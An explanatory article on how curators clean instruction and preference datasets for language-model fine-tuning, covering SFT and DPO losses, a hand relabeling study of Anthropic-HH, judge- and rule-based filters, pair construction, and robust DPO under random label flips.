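# Joint cleaning of prompts, responses and annotations in instruction and alignment datasets

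## What a training example contains and how it goes wrong

A large language model is first trained to predict each next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. It can then continue a text, but it answers questions inconsistently and does not reliably decline dangerous requests. Developers improve both behaviors through fine-tuning, which is further training on a much smaller set of examples. Each example contains a prompt (the instruction or question, plus any earlier turns of the conversation) and at least one response. Many examples also include a judgment of the responses by a person or another model.

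The prompt in a training example may be too vague to have a good answer, the response may be false, and the annotator may have preferred the worse of two responses. Curators therefore clean their datasets before training by dropping some examples and correcting others. They disagree about what to look for, and much of that disagreement stems from what an example contains and how training uses it.

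### Instruction data and preference data

An instruction dataset contains one response per prompt for the model to imitate. A preference dataset contains two responses per prompt and a label, the annotation that marks one response as better. The response marked as better is the chosen response, and the other is the rejected response. The prompt and its two responses make up a preference pair.

Annotations in instruction data describe a single item, because there is nothing to compare. They may be topic tags on the prompt, a quality rating, or a record that someone checked the answer. In preference data the annotation is the label itself, though annotators often produce something more detailed first. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook, covers the main methods. Some projects ask people to compare two responses on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is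 much better". Others collect a separate rating for each response and build pairs from the ratings. In mathematics, a program can label the pairs by taking a correct answer as chosen and an incorrect one as rejected. Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale, which doesn't allow ties, but the developers still reduced each rating to a binary signal for training, as Lambert notes in the book's 2026 web edition. This discards the annotator's judgment of the size of the difference and of the quality of both responses.

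The same few public datasets recur in research on cleaning, partly because developers rarely publish human preference data together with how they collected it. *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025), a benchmark of 13 cleaning methods, describes four of the six datasets below and gives their sizes.

- Anthropic-HH has 169,352 pairs. Crowdworkers conversed with Anthropic's models and picked the more helpful of two responses or, in a separate split where they tried to provoke harmful output, the less harmful one.
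- UltraFeedback has 60,917 pairs in its usual form. Seventeen models wrote the responses, and GPT-4 scored them for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness.
- PKU-SafeRLHF has 81,105 pairs on harmful prompts, which language models wrote to cover 19 categories of harm. People and AI annotated the pairs together.
- HelpSteer2, from the chipmaker NVIDIA, has 9,125 pairs. Annotators first rated single responses on five attributes, and crowdworkers compared the pairs in a later release.
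- WildChat is a collection of real conversations between users and ChatGPT. It has no preference labels, and curators use it mainly as a source of prompts.
- TuluDPO is the set of preference pairs that the Allen Institute for AI assembled for its Tülu 3 models.

This kind of pooling limits what anyone can check later. *Whose Gold?* (2026) points out that the original HelpSteer2 release contains aggregated scores without annotator identities, so nobody can use it to study who disagreed with whom.

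### How training uses an example

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce the given response. For a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ made of the tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, the loss, which is the quantity that training tries to make small, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model with weights $\theta$, and $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the probability it gives to token $y_t$ after the prompt and the earlier tokens of the response. The sum covers only the response because, as Lambert explains, developers mask the prompt tokens from the loss. The prompt still affects the prediction, but the model is not trained to write prompts.

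Preference data needs some way to turn comparisons into a training signal. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry formula, which two statisticians published in 1952:

$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The left side is the probability that a judge prefers the chosen response $y_c$ to the rejected response $y_r$. The function $r$ gives each response a numerical score, and $\sigma$ maps the difference between the scores to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and if the chosen response scores one point higher, the probability is about 0.73.

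Nobody knows the true $r$, so developers approximate it with a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a score. They train it by minimizing $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r))$ over the labeled pairs. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers then train the language model to write responses that score highly. Curators also use reward models to inspect data. The reward gap is the score of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, and a negative gap means that the reward model scored the rejected response higher, contrary to the label.

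An LLM judge does similar work without special training. It is a general language model prompted to rate a response or pick the better of two. *AIR* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), for example, used open models such as Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to score each response from 0 to 9, then built preference pairs from the scores. Judges have their own weaknesses, including sensitivity to the order of the responses. When two responses differ only slightly, GPT-4 may choose each about half the time over repeated trials.

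Direct preference optimization (DPO) removes the separate reward model. The method comes from *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), by Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, who showed that the language model's own probabilities can play the part of the score. The loss for one pair is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(m), \qquad m = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}$$

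The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model taken before preference training, usually after SFT. Each fraction measures how much more likely the response has become since then. The constant $\beta$ controls how close the model stays to the reference, and the margin $m$ is the chosen response's current lead over the rejected one.

This example uses $\beta = 0.1$, as Yeh and Li do. At the start of training, the model equals the reference, so both fractions are 1, the margin is 0 and the loss is 0.69. If training makes the chosen response 7.4 times as likely as under the reference, and the rejected response one twentieth as likely, the natural logarithms of those ratios are about 2 and −3. The margin is then 0.1 × (2 + 3) = 0.5, $\sigma$ of the margin is 0.62, and the loss falls to 0.47.

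### What a bad part does to training

The effect of each kind of fault follows from the gradient of the DPO loss, which gives the direction and size of the change that one pair makes to the weights:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\, \sigma(-m)\, \big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_c \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)\big]$$

Training moves against the gradient, so it pushes the chosen response up and the rejected response down with a force proportional to $\sigma(-m)$. This factor is large when the model's ranking of the pair contradicts the label and small when the two agree.

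A wrong label swaps the two terms in the bracket, so training pushes the better response down and the worse one up. In the numerical case, the right label gives a margin of 0.5 and a weight $\sigma(-m)$ of 0.38. The wrong label gives a margin of −0.5, a weight of 0.62 and a loss of 0.97, so the gradient is about 65 percent larger than with the right label. This imbalance grows as the model gets better at ranking such pairs. Swapping the responses back fully restores the intended signal, which is one reason theorists often model bad preference data as labels that flip at random.

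In SFT, a bad response is the target, and the model learns to produce it. In preference training, only the difference between the two responses' scores matters. Scores of 9 and 8 give the same Bradley-Terry probability, 0.73, as scores of 2 and 1, so two poor responses in the right order are legitimate data for a reward model. Such pairs are more problematic for DPO, because the update pushes up the chosen response however poor it is, and swapping the label only pushes up the other poor response. The chosen response does not always become more probable, though. DPO only has to widen the margin, so, as Lambert describes, it can lower the probability of both responses as long as the rejected one falls further. Developers commonly run SFT on the chosen responses before running DPO on the pairs, as Yeh and Li do, and a poor chosen response then does damage in both stages. However, Lambert argues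 that a chosen response is often only better than its alternative, and that models can still learn from well-labeled comparisons in which every response is incorrect.

None of these losses has a term for prompt quality, so a bad prompt does its harm through the responses and labels it produces. If a user asks for product descriptions but supplies no products, SFT on an invented answer trains the model to invent. In a preference pair, a prompt that doesn't make clear what the user wants makes the label close to random. Suppose a share $p$ of annotators would prefer the response $y_c$. The average DPO loss over all annotators is lowest where $\sigma(m) = p$, so an even split should give a margin of zero. Most datasets, however, keep only one label per pair, so training pushes the margin toward that label as strongly as it would if every annotator agreed.

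### Six sources of unreliability

Few researchers have gone through preference data by hand to find out how often each fault occurs. Yeh, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment*, did so for Anthropic-HH. They randomly sampled 80 pairs from the helpfulness split and 80 from the harmlessness split. Three members of their laboratory, all familiar with the dataset, relabeled each pair and wrote down their reasons. Unlike the original crowdworkers, who had to pick a winner, they could also answer "both are good" or "both are bad". A majority vote decided each pair's label.

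A majority of the three annotators voted against the original label in about 25 percent of the pairs and judged both responses bad in another 25 percent. Fewer than 5 percent ended in a three-way split. Agreement among the annotators was moderate, with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.46, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

The researchers then looked at the pairs that had a reversed label, two bad responses, or disagreement among the annotators. They gave each pair a code for what had gone wrong and grouped the codes into six sources of unreliability.

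The simplest error is a mislabeled preference pair, where the worse response is marked as chosen. In one example, a user who has been discussing date ideas says that board games sound great and asks for other date ideas. In the chosen response, the assistant boasts of its expertise in board games and offers to design one. The rejected response is the one that gives the user what they wanted, with suggestions of dancing, a hike or cooking together.

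Subjective questions without context have no answer that suits everyone. In one example, a user asks for more places to visit in San Diego. One response lists Legoland and the zoo, and the other lists shopping and craft beer. Which is better depends on who is visiting, and the annotator doesn't know that.

Annotators may also apply different criteria. For example, a user looking for a program that reads books aloud mentions that most of the books are in epub format. The chosen response asks about budget and format, while the rejected one immediately names some programs. An annotator who values precision will favor the chosen response, while one who values speed will favor the rejected one.

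Annotators sometimes share a criterion but apply it with different strictness. For example, a user has just moved and wants to meet people. One response disclaims expertise and offers to find a suitable service, and the other recounts sociological research on friendship and jobs. A strict annotator would call both useless, while a lenient one would slightly prefer the first.

In some pairs, both responses are harmful. For example, a user asks whether to rob a neighbor's house late at night, and both responses discuss the timing instead of discouraging the burglary. The prompt is also flawed, because it includes an earlier turn in which the model suggested ways to break in.

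In the last group, both responses contain false or irrelevant material. In one example, a user explains the joke in which Six is afraid of Seven because "seven ate nine". One response digresses into Taoist mythology, and the other is a request for the homophone of "seven" and "ate". Neither shows an understanding of the joke.

Yeh and colleagues report how often each source appeared in two groups of pairs.

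| Source of unreliability | Pairs with low annotator agreement | Pairs where both responses were bad |
|---|---|---|
| Mislabeling | 2% | 0% |
| Subjective question, missing context | 28% | 0% |
| Different criteria | 29% | 25% |
| Different thresholds | 37% | 0% |
| Both responses harmful | 0% | 39% |
| Both responses false or irrelevant | 4% | 36% |

The table leaves out the pairs on which the new annotators clearly preferred the rejected response, where most plain mistakes should be, so the 2 percent is not the rate of wrong labels in Anthropic-HH. The omitted pairs made up a quarter of the sample, and the paper does not break them down by source. The 25 percent for different criteria among pairs that everyone thought bad is also surprising, but probably arises because one of the codes under that heading covers pairs whose two responses have different flaws, such as one cut short and the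 other untrue.

The samples are also small, with only about 40 pairs in the group with two bad responses. Sampling error alone could shift the 25 percent figure for reversed labels by roughly seven points either way. The new annotators came from a single laboratory and agreed only moderately among themselves, so their majority verdict cannot settle which label was right. The study is better evidence that the six sources exist than of how common they are in other datasets, and Yeh and colleagues call for broader research on that point.

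Two later studies of annotators make the mixture more believable. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) recorded how people read two responses before choosing between them, and found that they tended to skip the later part of each, more so in the one they rejected. Skipping text could plausibly cause mistakes, although the study found no link between reading less and disagreeing more. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) looked for similar items that the same annotator had scored at least 15 points apart. In PRISM, a dataset with participants from 75 countries, the median annotator had done this on more than half of the similar items they rated, and in another dataset, PluriHarms, on about a third. Not all of this is error, because similar items can deserve different scores, but it suggests that criteria and thresholds vary within one person as well as between people.

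Of the six sources, only mislabeling can be fixed by swapping the two responses. When the question is subjective or the annotators' standards differ, a swap only replaces one defensible label with another. If both responses are bad, neither is worth imitating, whichever one is labeled as better. The sources are also not independent, since Yeh and colleagues trace some of the mislabeling and much of the subjectivity to weak prompts, such as bare greetings or a request to guess the user's eye color.

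Published cleaning rules differ on which examples to remove. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) includes an audit prompt for Anthropic-HH that tells an LLM judge to compare similar records and report a contradiction only if a label is objectively flipped. The judge must not report pairs in which both options are poor or the choice is a toss-up, so the burglary pair would stay in the dataset. Yeh and Li first describe cleaning as a search for incorrectly annotated pairs, but their formal definition counts an example as low-quality if its prompt is poor, its responses are poor or its label is unreliable. Under that definition, the burglary pair must be removed whichever response the label favors.

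A curator has to decide whether to test the label, the prompt, the responses, or how they fit together, and whether to judge each part separately or the example as a whole.

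## How dataset curators filter examples

Curators usually start with the tests that need the least computation, using programs to remove duplicates and malformed text. They then use language models to examine the remaining prompts and responses. For preference datasets, they must also build the pairs and check the labels. Developers vary this order and often merge steps. Each test uses only some parts of an example, so it can miss faults in the other parts.

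### Duplicates and rule checks

A duplicated example has extra weight in training. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a common way to find duplicates, which Beam's developers use on pretraining text. They first hash each document into a short code that is the same for identical texts, and delete exact copies. To find near copies, they split each document into n-grams (overlapping runs of $n$ tokens) and compute a MinHash signature, a short list of numbers. The more n-grams two documents share, the more positions of their signatures match, so the developers can find likely duplicates without comparing every pair of documents. They then count the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one candidate into the other, and delete the lower-ranked document if the two are close enough.

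When curators deduplicate fine-tuning data, they must also choose which part of each example to compare. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports that, in one set of visual reasoning tasks, NVIDIA removed duplicates only when both the question and the answer matched exactly. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that the Allen Institute for AI kept 16 copies of each math prompt from one source because their responses differed. Comparing prompts alone would have removed 15 of every 16 copies.

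Rule checks are short programs that look for patterns, mostly in the response. In *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA discards examples that call a tool without defining it, as well as reasoning that repeats n-grams. It also removes responses with phrases such as "our nation", because some of the models that wrote its data had produced nationalistic narratives. The Allen Institute removes unfinished reasoning and mentions of other model developers, and it runs test cases on code. *LegalOne* (2026), which covers models for Chinese law, excludes truncated responses and Chinese responses that contain too much English.

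Such rules can fail badly when curators apply them to another language. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on Arabic-centered models, found that a minimum average word length of 3.5 characters rejected 19.7 percent of a sample of classical and religious prose, while a minimum of 3.2 rejected none of it. Another rule rejected text with too high a share of capitals, but counted only letters that have upper and lower case. Arabic letters have no case, so a single acronym such as OPEC could make an Arabic paragraph count as all capitals. This rule removed 22.4 percent of one news source. The Jais team now accepts a set of rules only after inspecting samples of the text the rules keep and remove.

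Curators also look for overlap with test questions, because a model trained on a benchmark will score too well on it. The Allen Institute removes training data that matches at least half of the 8-grams in a test item. A 30-token question contains 23 8-grams, so a training example that matches 12 of them is removed. For preference data, the institute checks only the prompts. *Jais 2* (2026), which presents an Arabic-centered model family, describes a check for similar meaning as well as shared wording. The developers find the closest test item for each synthetic training example and have an LLM judge decide whether the two are too alike.

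### Tests of the prompt

Some tests use only the prompt. The Allen Institute sorted its prompts by topic, then removed or thinned out those irrelevant to its model, such as requests for images and the many bare greetings in WildChat. *LLM-jp-4* (Liu, Kawahara and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar step for a family of Japanese models, in which an LLM judge removed questions about the model itself, which separate data covered. Neither test measures whether a prompt is clear enough to answer.

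InsTag (Lu et al., 2023) uses ChatGPT to tag each prompt with its topics, tasks and requirements. A prompt's complexity is its number of tags, and a dataset's diversity is the share of all known tags that its prompts cover. For example, "Write a polite email in French declining a wedding invitation" might get the tags email writing, French, politeness and refusal, for a complexity of 4. To select a subset, Lu and colleagues went through the prompts from the most tags to the fewest and added a prompt only if it had a tag that the subset still lacked. A long, confused prompt can also get many tags, so the count is a poor measure of clarity. Researchers now use InsTag mainly as a baseline for newer selection methods, while developers use topic tags to balance their datasets.

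Curators can also judge a prompt by the responses models give to it. NVIDIA did this in *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), sorting coding tasks by how many of eight sampled solutions came close to a known fix.

### Tests of the response

Most tests of a response also use the prompt, since an answer is only relevant to a particular question. The most common signal is a rating from an LLM judge. AlpaGasus (Chen et al., 2023) popularized this method. It used ChatGPT to rate 52,002 examples from 0 to 5 and trained on the 9,229 that scored at least 4.5.

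Developers still filter this way, with stronger judges and more criteria. LegalOne uses a judge to rate the prompt, reasoning and answer together from 1 to 10 on several criteria, and removes the example if any score is below 7. Liu and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to rate each response's accuracy, fluency, detail, relevance and overall quality on a five-point scale, and kept only responses that scored 5 on every criterion. In longer conversations, they rated each turn separately and removed the second turn if it failed.

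Whether an example passes the filters depends heavily on the response, even when the prompt stays the same. From one set of 50,000 math prompts, 27,040 examples passed all of the SFT filters when the answers came with little reasoning, and 35,774 passed when they came with a medium amount. However, gpt-oss-120b both wrote and judged these answers, and a judge may rate its own output too highly. NVIDIA acknowledges this risk for a translation pipeline in which one model both translates and grades.

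High thresholds still let some bad examples through. *DKL* (2026), a study of how to teach models the contents of books, used Llama 3.1 70B to rate question-answer pairs from 1 to 10 and removed every pair that scored below 10. This removed about 71 percent of the pairs that people had called ill-formed, but the rest had scored 10 and were kept. The same rule cut the full collection, which the study used for testing, from 2,694 pairs to 1,867.

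Checking answers sometimes reveals bad prompts. *It Takes Workflows to Evolve Better Workflows* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to check each reference answer against its question. GPT-5.4 flagged 203 of 21,570 examples because their answers looked wrong. Of these, 79 were unanswerable questions about financial documents and 36 were programming problems that relied on a missing figure, so more than half of the 203 had faulty prompts.

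A reward-model score, $r(x, y)$, also rates a response to a given prompt, but a fixed cutoff for all prompts is hard to justify. The model is trained on comparisons between responses to the same prompt, and the loss depends only on the difference between their scores. Adding the same amount to every score on one prompt wouldn't change the loss, so training doesn't determine whether a score of 3 on one prompt is as good as a 3 on another. The reward gap avoids this problem because it compares two responses to the same prompt.

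Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts a response. For a response of $T$ tokens, it is

$$\text{ppl}(y \mid x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right)$$

Perplexity is $e$ raised to the power of the average SFT loss per token. A perplexity of 10 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had been choosing among ten equally likely tokens. High perplexity can come from garbled text or from an unusual but excellent answer, and low perplexity can come from fluent prose or endless repetition, so curators rarely use it alone to judge quality.

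The instruction-following difficulty (IFD) ratio compares the perplexity of a response with and without its prompt:

$$\text{IFD}(x, y) = \frac{\text{ppl}(y \mid x)}{\text{ppl}(y)}$$

One filter divides a response's perplexity after the prompt by its perplexity alone, so a response with perplexities of 12 and 20 has a ratio of 0.6. Li and colleagues introduced the ratio in 2023 using average losses, and switched to perplexities in a 2024 follow-up called Superfiltering. They discarded examples with a ratio above 1, where the prompt made the response harder to predict, and trained on those with the highest ratios below 1. They reasoned that a model still has something to learn from an example if the prompt gives it little help in predicting the response. However, the prompt also gives little help in predicting an off-topic response, and the ratio doesn't measure whether an answer is true.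 Like InsTag, the ratio is now mostly a research baseline. The SFT filters for Olmo 3 and LLM-jp-4 rely on rules, topics and judges instead.

### Building preference pairs

Developers of modern preference datasets usually collect several responses to each prompt and choose two, so the rule for choosing also acts as a filter. The rule uses the responses' scores and often their lengths.

Liu and colleagues sampled four responses per prompt from the model they were training, which makes the responses on-policy. The judge gpt-oss-120b then scored each one separately from 1 to 10 for helpfulness. The highest-scoring response became the chosen one and the lowest-scoring the rejected one, and if several tied for last place, the researchers could use two of them in separate pairs. A pair had to meet three conditions:

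- The best score was greater than 6.
- The best and worst scores differed by at least 2.
- The longer final answer had at most 1.5 times as many tokens as the shorter.

Scores of 7 and 5 meet the first two conditions, as do 10 and 8, but 6 and 1 do not. The researchers thus required both a good response to imitate and a clear contrast. The process produced 154,561 pairs for the smaller of their two models and 144,131 for the larger.

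Safety pairs had their own scale from 1 to 5, and a pair was kept only if its best score was above 3 and its scores differed by at least 1. The judge's instructions reserve 1 and 2 for safety violations, while 3 means safe but not useful or otherwise seriously flawed. When both responses are harmful, as in the burglary example from Anthropic-HH, the best score should be 2 at most, so the pair is dropped. But a pair with scores of 4 and 3 passes the filter even though both responses are safe, and it trains the model on usefulness more than on safety.

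The Allen Institute used two methods to build preference pairs for Olmo 3. In one, a large model wrote the chosen response and a much smaller one wrote the rejected response, without a judge. In the other, GPT-4.1 scored responses from several models, always including weak ones, and the institute used the worst as the rejected response. For the reasoning version of Olmo 3, the institute applied its topic and model-identity filters only to the chosen responses, on the theory that a faulty rejected response may provide a useful contrast.

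Judges tend to prefer longer responses, and large models tend to write them, so both methods produce chosen responses that are too long. In a fifth of the judged pairs, the chosen response was at least 538 tokens longer than the rejected one. For the non-reasoning version, the institute limited the difference to 100 tokens in ordinary chat and multi-turn conversations. The ratio test in LLM-jp-4 would exclude a pair with answers of 20 and 60 tokens, which this limit allows, and keep a pair with answers of 1,000 and 1,200 tokens, which this limit excludes.

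### Checking the label

Labels that come with a dataset need a separate check. Curators score both responses again and look for disagreement with the label, such as a negative reward gap or a higher judge rating for the rejected response. Although this test uses the prompt, both responses and the label, curators usually use it to judge only the label. *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) notes that most methods of selecting preference data rely on outside signals like these. The curators of the Skywork-Reward-V2 reward models added human verification, and those of the UltraMix preference mixture also rated the prompts.

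A second check is less useful when a judge produced the labels. In LLM-jp-4, the same scores determine which response is chosen and whether the pair is kept, so the filter can't catch mistakes in the scores.

Curators can also filter examples by annotator. *Users as Annotators* (2025) estimates how attentively each user compares responses and keeps only labels from the top 80 percent of users. DPO on the smaller dataset produced an average reward score more than 10 percent higher than DPO on all the data. This filter also discards any correct labels from inattentive users.

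### Removing, flipping, rewriting and regenerating

A curator who finds a fault can remove the example, flip its label, rewrite the prompt or regenerate a response. *Clean an existing preference dataset*, a tutorial from the annotation-tool maker Argilla, shows an early use of removal and flipping. The dataset, Orca DPO pairs, had 12,859 pairs and always marked the response from GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 as the better one. Argilla shuffled the two responses in each pair to reduce the effect of order, then had GPT-4 Turbo rate both.

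GPT-4 Turbo rated the rejected response above the chosen one in about 2,000 pairs, and Argilla swapped the two responses in each. About 4,000 pairs received equal ratings. Argilla removed these ties, then removed pairs whose chosen response scored below 8 and pairs whose prompt closely matched a training problem in GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics. This left 5,922 pairs. The last two rules must have removed roughly 3,000 pairs with unequal ratings, so most of the cleaning consisted of removing pairs, often for reasons unrelated to wrong labels.

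Argilla reports that a model trained on the 5,922 pairs did better than the same model trained on the full original dataset. Argilla had both flipped labels and removed pairs with ties, low scores or overlapping prompts, so the comparison doesn't show which change helped.

Rewriting the prompt saves examples that a filter would otherwise remove, but the old responses and label may no longer fit the new prompt. Jais 2 took prompts from public preference collections and regenerated them as better instructions. To expand the dataset, it had the team's own model answer the new prompts and a stronger LLM critique each answer and provide a preferred response. The report counts more than 200,000 pairs in total but gives no score threshold for them.

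Liu and colleagues rewrote questions and answers together in the data for an earlier training stage. They instructed gpt-oss-120b to add a short neutral description if important context was missing. This makes the question answerable, but the added context may not be what the original user had in mind.

The remedy can also depend on which part of an example is faulty. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) covers coding tasks that each pair a description of a software problem with tests for the solution. An LLM judge rejected 30 percent of the tasks because their tests were so loose that a wrong solution might pass. It rewrote the description in another 16.4 percent, where only the description was faulty.

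Regeneration keeps the prompt and replaces the response. The Allen Institute replaced answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with answers from GPT-4.1. When a reasoning trace had been cut off, the institute ran the original model again with twice the length limit and discarded the example only if the new trace was also incomplete. NVIDIA also retried before discarding when it translated pretraining text. It sent any translation that scored below 75 out of 100 back to the model with a list of the translation's errors, and kept the new version only if it passed the same check.

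### Five examples under the LLM-jp-4 rules

The invented examples below show which faults the helpfulness rules in LLM-jp-4 would catch. Each prompt has four responses, and the lengths given are for the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring ones.

| Prompt | Fault | Judge scores | Lengths in tokens | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Improve my cover letter", with no letter attached | The prompt lacks the text it refers to | 8, 7, 6, 5 | 220 and 190 | Kept |
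| "At what temperature does water boil on top of Everest?" | The best-scored answer is 85°C, while the worst-scored gives the correct figure of about 70°C | 9, 8, 7, 6 | 60 and 45 | Kept |
| "Translate this sonnet into Basque, keeping the rhymes" | All four translations are poor | 5, 4, 3, 2 | 130 and 120 | Dropped, best score too low |
| "Is a cat or a dog the better pet?" | The answer is a matter of taste | 8, 8, 7, 7 | 120 and 110 | Dropped, difference too small |
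| "How do vaccines work?" | None | 9, 8, 7, 6 | 300 and 150 | Dropped, length ratio of 2 |

The cover letter example passes because the judge scores only responses. The highest-scoring response is a polished letter that the model invented, so DPO would train the model to invent a letter instead of asking for the missing text. A stricter judge might have given every invented letter a low score, so whether the example passes depends on how the judge scores responses to a prompt that has no proper answer.

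The Everest pair has the wrong label, but its scores differ by 3 and its length ratio is 1.33. No threshold on these numbers can catch the mistake, because the judge's error produced them. Comparing the responses with a reference answer could expose it, and flipping the label would then correct the pair.

The question about pets fails only because this judge had no strong preference. If another judge liked dogs and scored the responses 8 and 6, the pair would pass the filter and its label would reflect that judge's taste. The vaccine example is sound but still fails. A length limit of 2 would keep it, but would also admit more pairs in which the judge preferred a response mainly because it was longer.

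## The view that labels are what needs cleaning

On one view, only the label in a preference pair can be an error. Users will send the deployed model vague prompts, and a reward model will have to score bad answers, so removing either from the dataset makes it less representative of what the models will receive. A response that gives the wrong boiling point for water is still useful, because a reward model learns to score such answers low only from examples of them. A label that marks this response as better is harmful, because it trains the reward model to score such answers high.

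Defects are also easiest to define in labels. A label is wrong if the chosen response is the worse of the two, whereas curators have no agreed test for a good prompt. Cleaning labels is therefore a standard statistical problem, learning from binary labels when some are reversed, and theorists can prove how much damage a given error rate does. Wrong labels are also easy to fix, since swapping two responses requires no new writing.

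The argument is strongest for reward models. It is weaker for DPO, where the quality of the chosen responses also matters, and it hardly applies to SFT, which has no preference labels.

### A model of random flips

The usual model treats annotation as two steps. First, an annotator compares responses $y_a$ and $y_b$ and favors $y_a$ with the Bradley-Terry probability $s = \sigma(r(x,y_a) - r(x,y_b))$. Then an accident, such as a lapse of attention, reverses the result with probability $\varepsilon$, the flip rate. The recorded label can favor $y_a$ in two ways, so

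$$P(\text{label favors } y_a) = (1-\varepsilon)\,s + \varepsilon\,(1-s)$$

If $s$ is 0.9 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.2, this comes to 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74. The expression also equals $\varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)s$, so a flip rate of 0.2 puts every probability between 0.2 and 0.8. The same response is still preferred, because 0.74 is above one half, but the preference looks weaker than it is. Ordinary DPO fitted to many such labels would learn a margin of about 1.05, the logarithm of 0.74/0.26, instead of the true margin of 2.20.

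Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, correct for this in the loss. Let $\ell_+$ be the ordinary DPO loss with the two responses in their correct order, and $\ell_-$ the loss with the order reversed. The aim is to minimize $\ell_+$, but nobody knows which order the dataset contains. The remedy is a mixture, $a$ times the loss in the recorded order plus $b$ times the loss in the opposite order, that equals $\ell_+$ on average. The recorded order is right with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and wrong with probability $\varepsilon$, so the average is

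$$\big[(1-\varepsilon)a + \varepsilon b\big]\,\ell_+ + \big[(1-\varepsilon)b + \varepsilon a\big]\,\ell_-$$

The first bracket must be 1 and the second 0. Solving the two equations gives $a = (1-\varepsilon)/(1-2\varepsilon)$ and $b = -\varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$, and therefore

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{robust}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(y_c, y_r) - \varepsilon\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(y_r, y_c)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

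where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(y_r, y_c)$ is the loss with the label swapped. The earlier pair with a margin of 0.5 had ordinary losses of 0.47 and 0.97 with the right and the wrong label. At a flip rate of 0.2, its robust losses are 0.31 and 1.14. Four right labels for every wrong one give an average of 0.47, exactly the loss on clean data.

The correction holds only on average. A pair's gradient weight rises from $\sigma(-m)$ to $\sigma(-m) + \varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$, which at a flip rate of 0.2 adds 1/3 to the weight of every pair, including those with wrong labels. The extra weight stays constant as the margin grows, so a model large enough to memorize individual labels can keep widening the margin on the wrong ones. An older variant called conservative DPO adds the two losses, with weights $1-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$, instead of subtracting one from the other. Its gradient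 weight is $\sigma(-m) - \varepsilon$, which reaches zero once the model gives the label a probability of $1-\varepsilon$. This limits memorization but shrinks the margins further.

Flips also raise the amount of data needed. For a simplified class of models, Chowdhury and colleagues prove an error bound that grows by a factor of $1/(1-2\varepsilon)$, where $\varepsilon$ is the flip rate, so matching clean data takes about $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many pairs. That is 2.8 times as many at a flip rate of 0.2 and 25 times at 0.4. By the same formula, halving the flip rate from 0.2 to 0.1 improves the bound as much as collecting 78 percent more pairs, which is a good reason to spend money on labels.

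In the main experiment, a GPT-2 model continued movie reviews, and a sentiment classifier supplied the true reward. After 40 percent of the labels were flipped at random, ordinary DPO reached an average reward of 0.88, conservative DPO 0.83 and robust DPO 0.99, the same as ordinary DPO on clean labels. These flips exactly matched the noise model that robust DPO assumes. On Anthropic-HH, with an assumed flip rate of 0.1, the advantage was smaller. Robust DPO improved the win rate of Llama-2-7B by 51 percent over SFT, compared with 46 percent for ordinary DPO.

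Developers cannot observe the flip rate of a real dataset, so Chowdhury and colleagues tune it by cross-validation. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, puts the rate between 0.05 and 0.2 for most real annotation.

### From a flip rate to a single label

The robust loss uses a rate for the whole dataset and never identifies a wrong label. A curator who wants to repair particular pairs needs evidence about each one. Suppose the flip rate is 0.2 and a judge, without seeing the label, gives a probability of 0.9 that the rejected response is really the better one. There are two ways to arrive at the recorded label:

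- The rejected response is better and the label flipped, with probability 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18.
- The chosen response is better and the label is intact, with probability 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08.

The label is therefore wrong with probability 0.18/0.26, or about 69 percent. This is well below the judge's 90 percent because the label is also evidence, from an annotator who is right four times out of five.

If a curator flips the labels on 100 such pairs, about 69 will be right and 31 wrong. That is better than leaving them alone, which would make only 31 right, but the 31 percent error rate is still higher than the 20 percent in the dataset as a whole. A curator with plenty of data may do better to drop these pairs, and Yeh and Li generally got better models from removing pairs than from flipping them.

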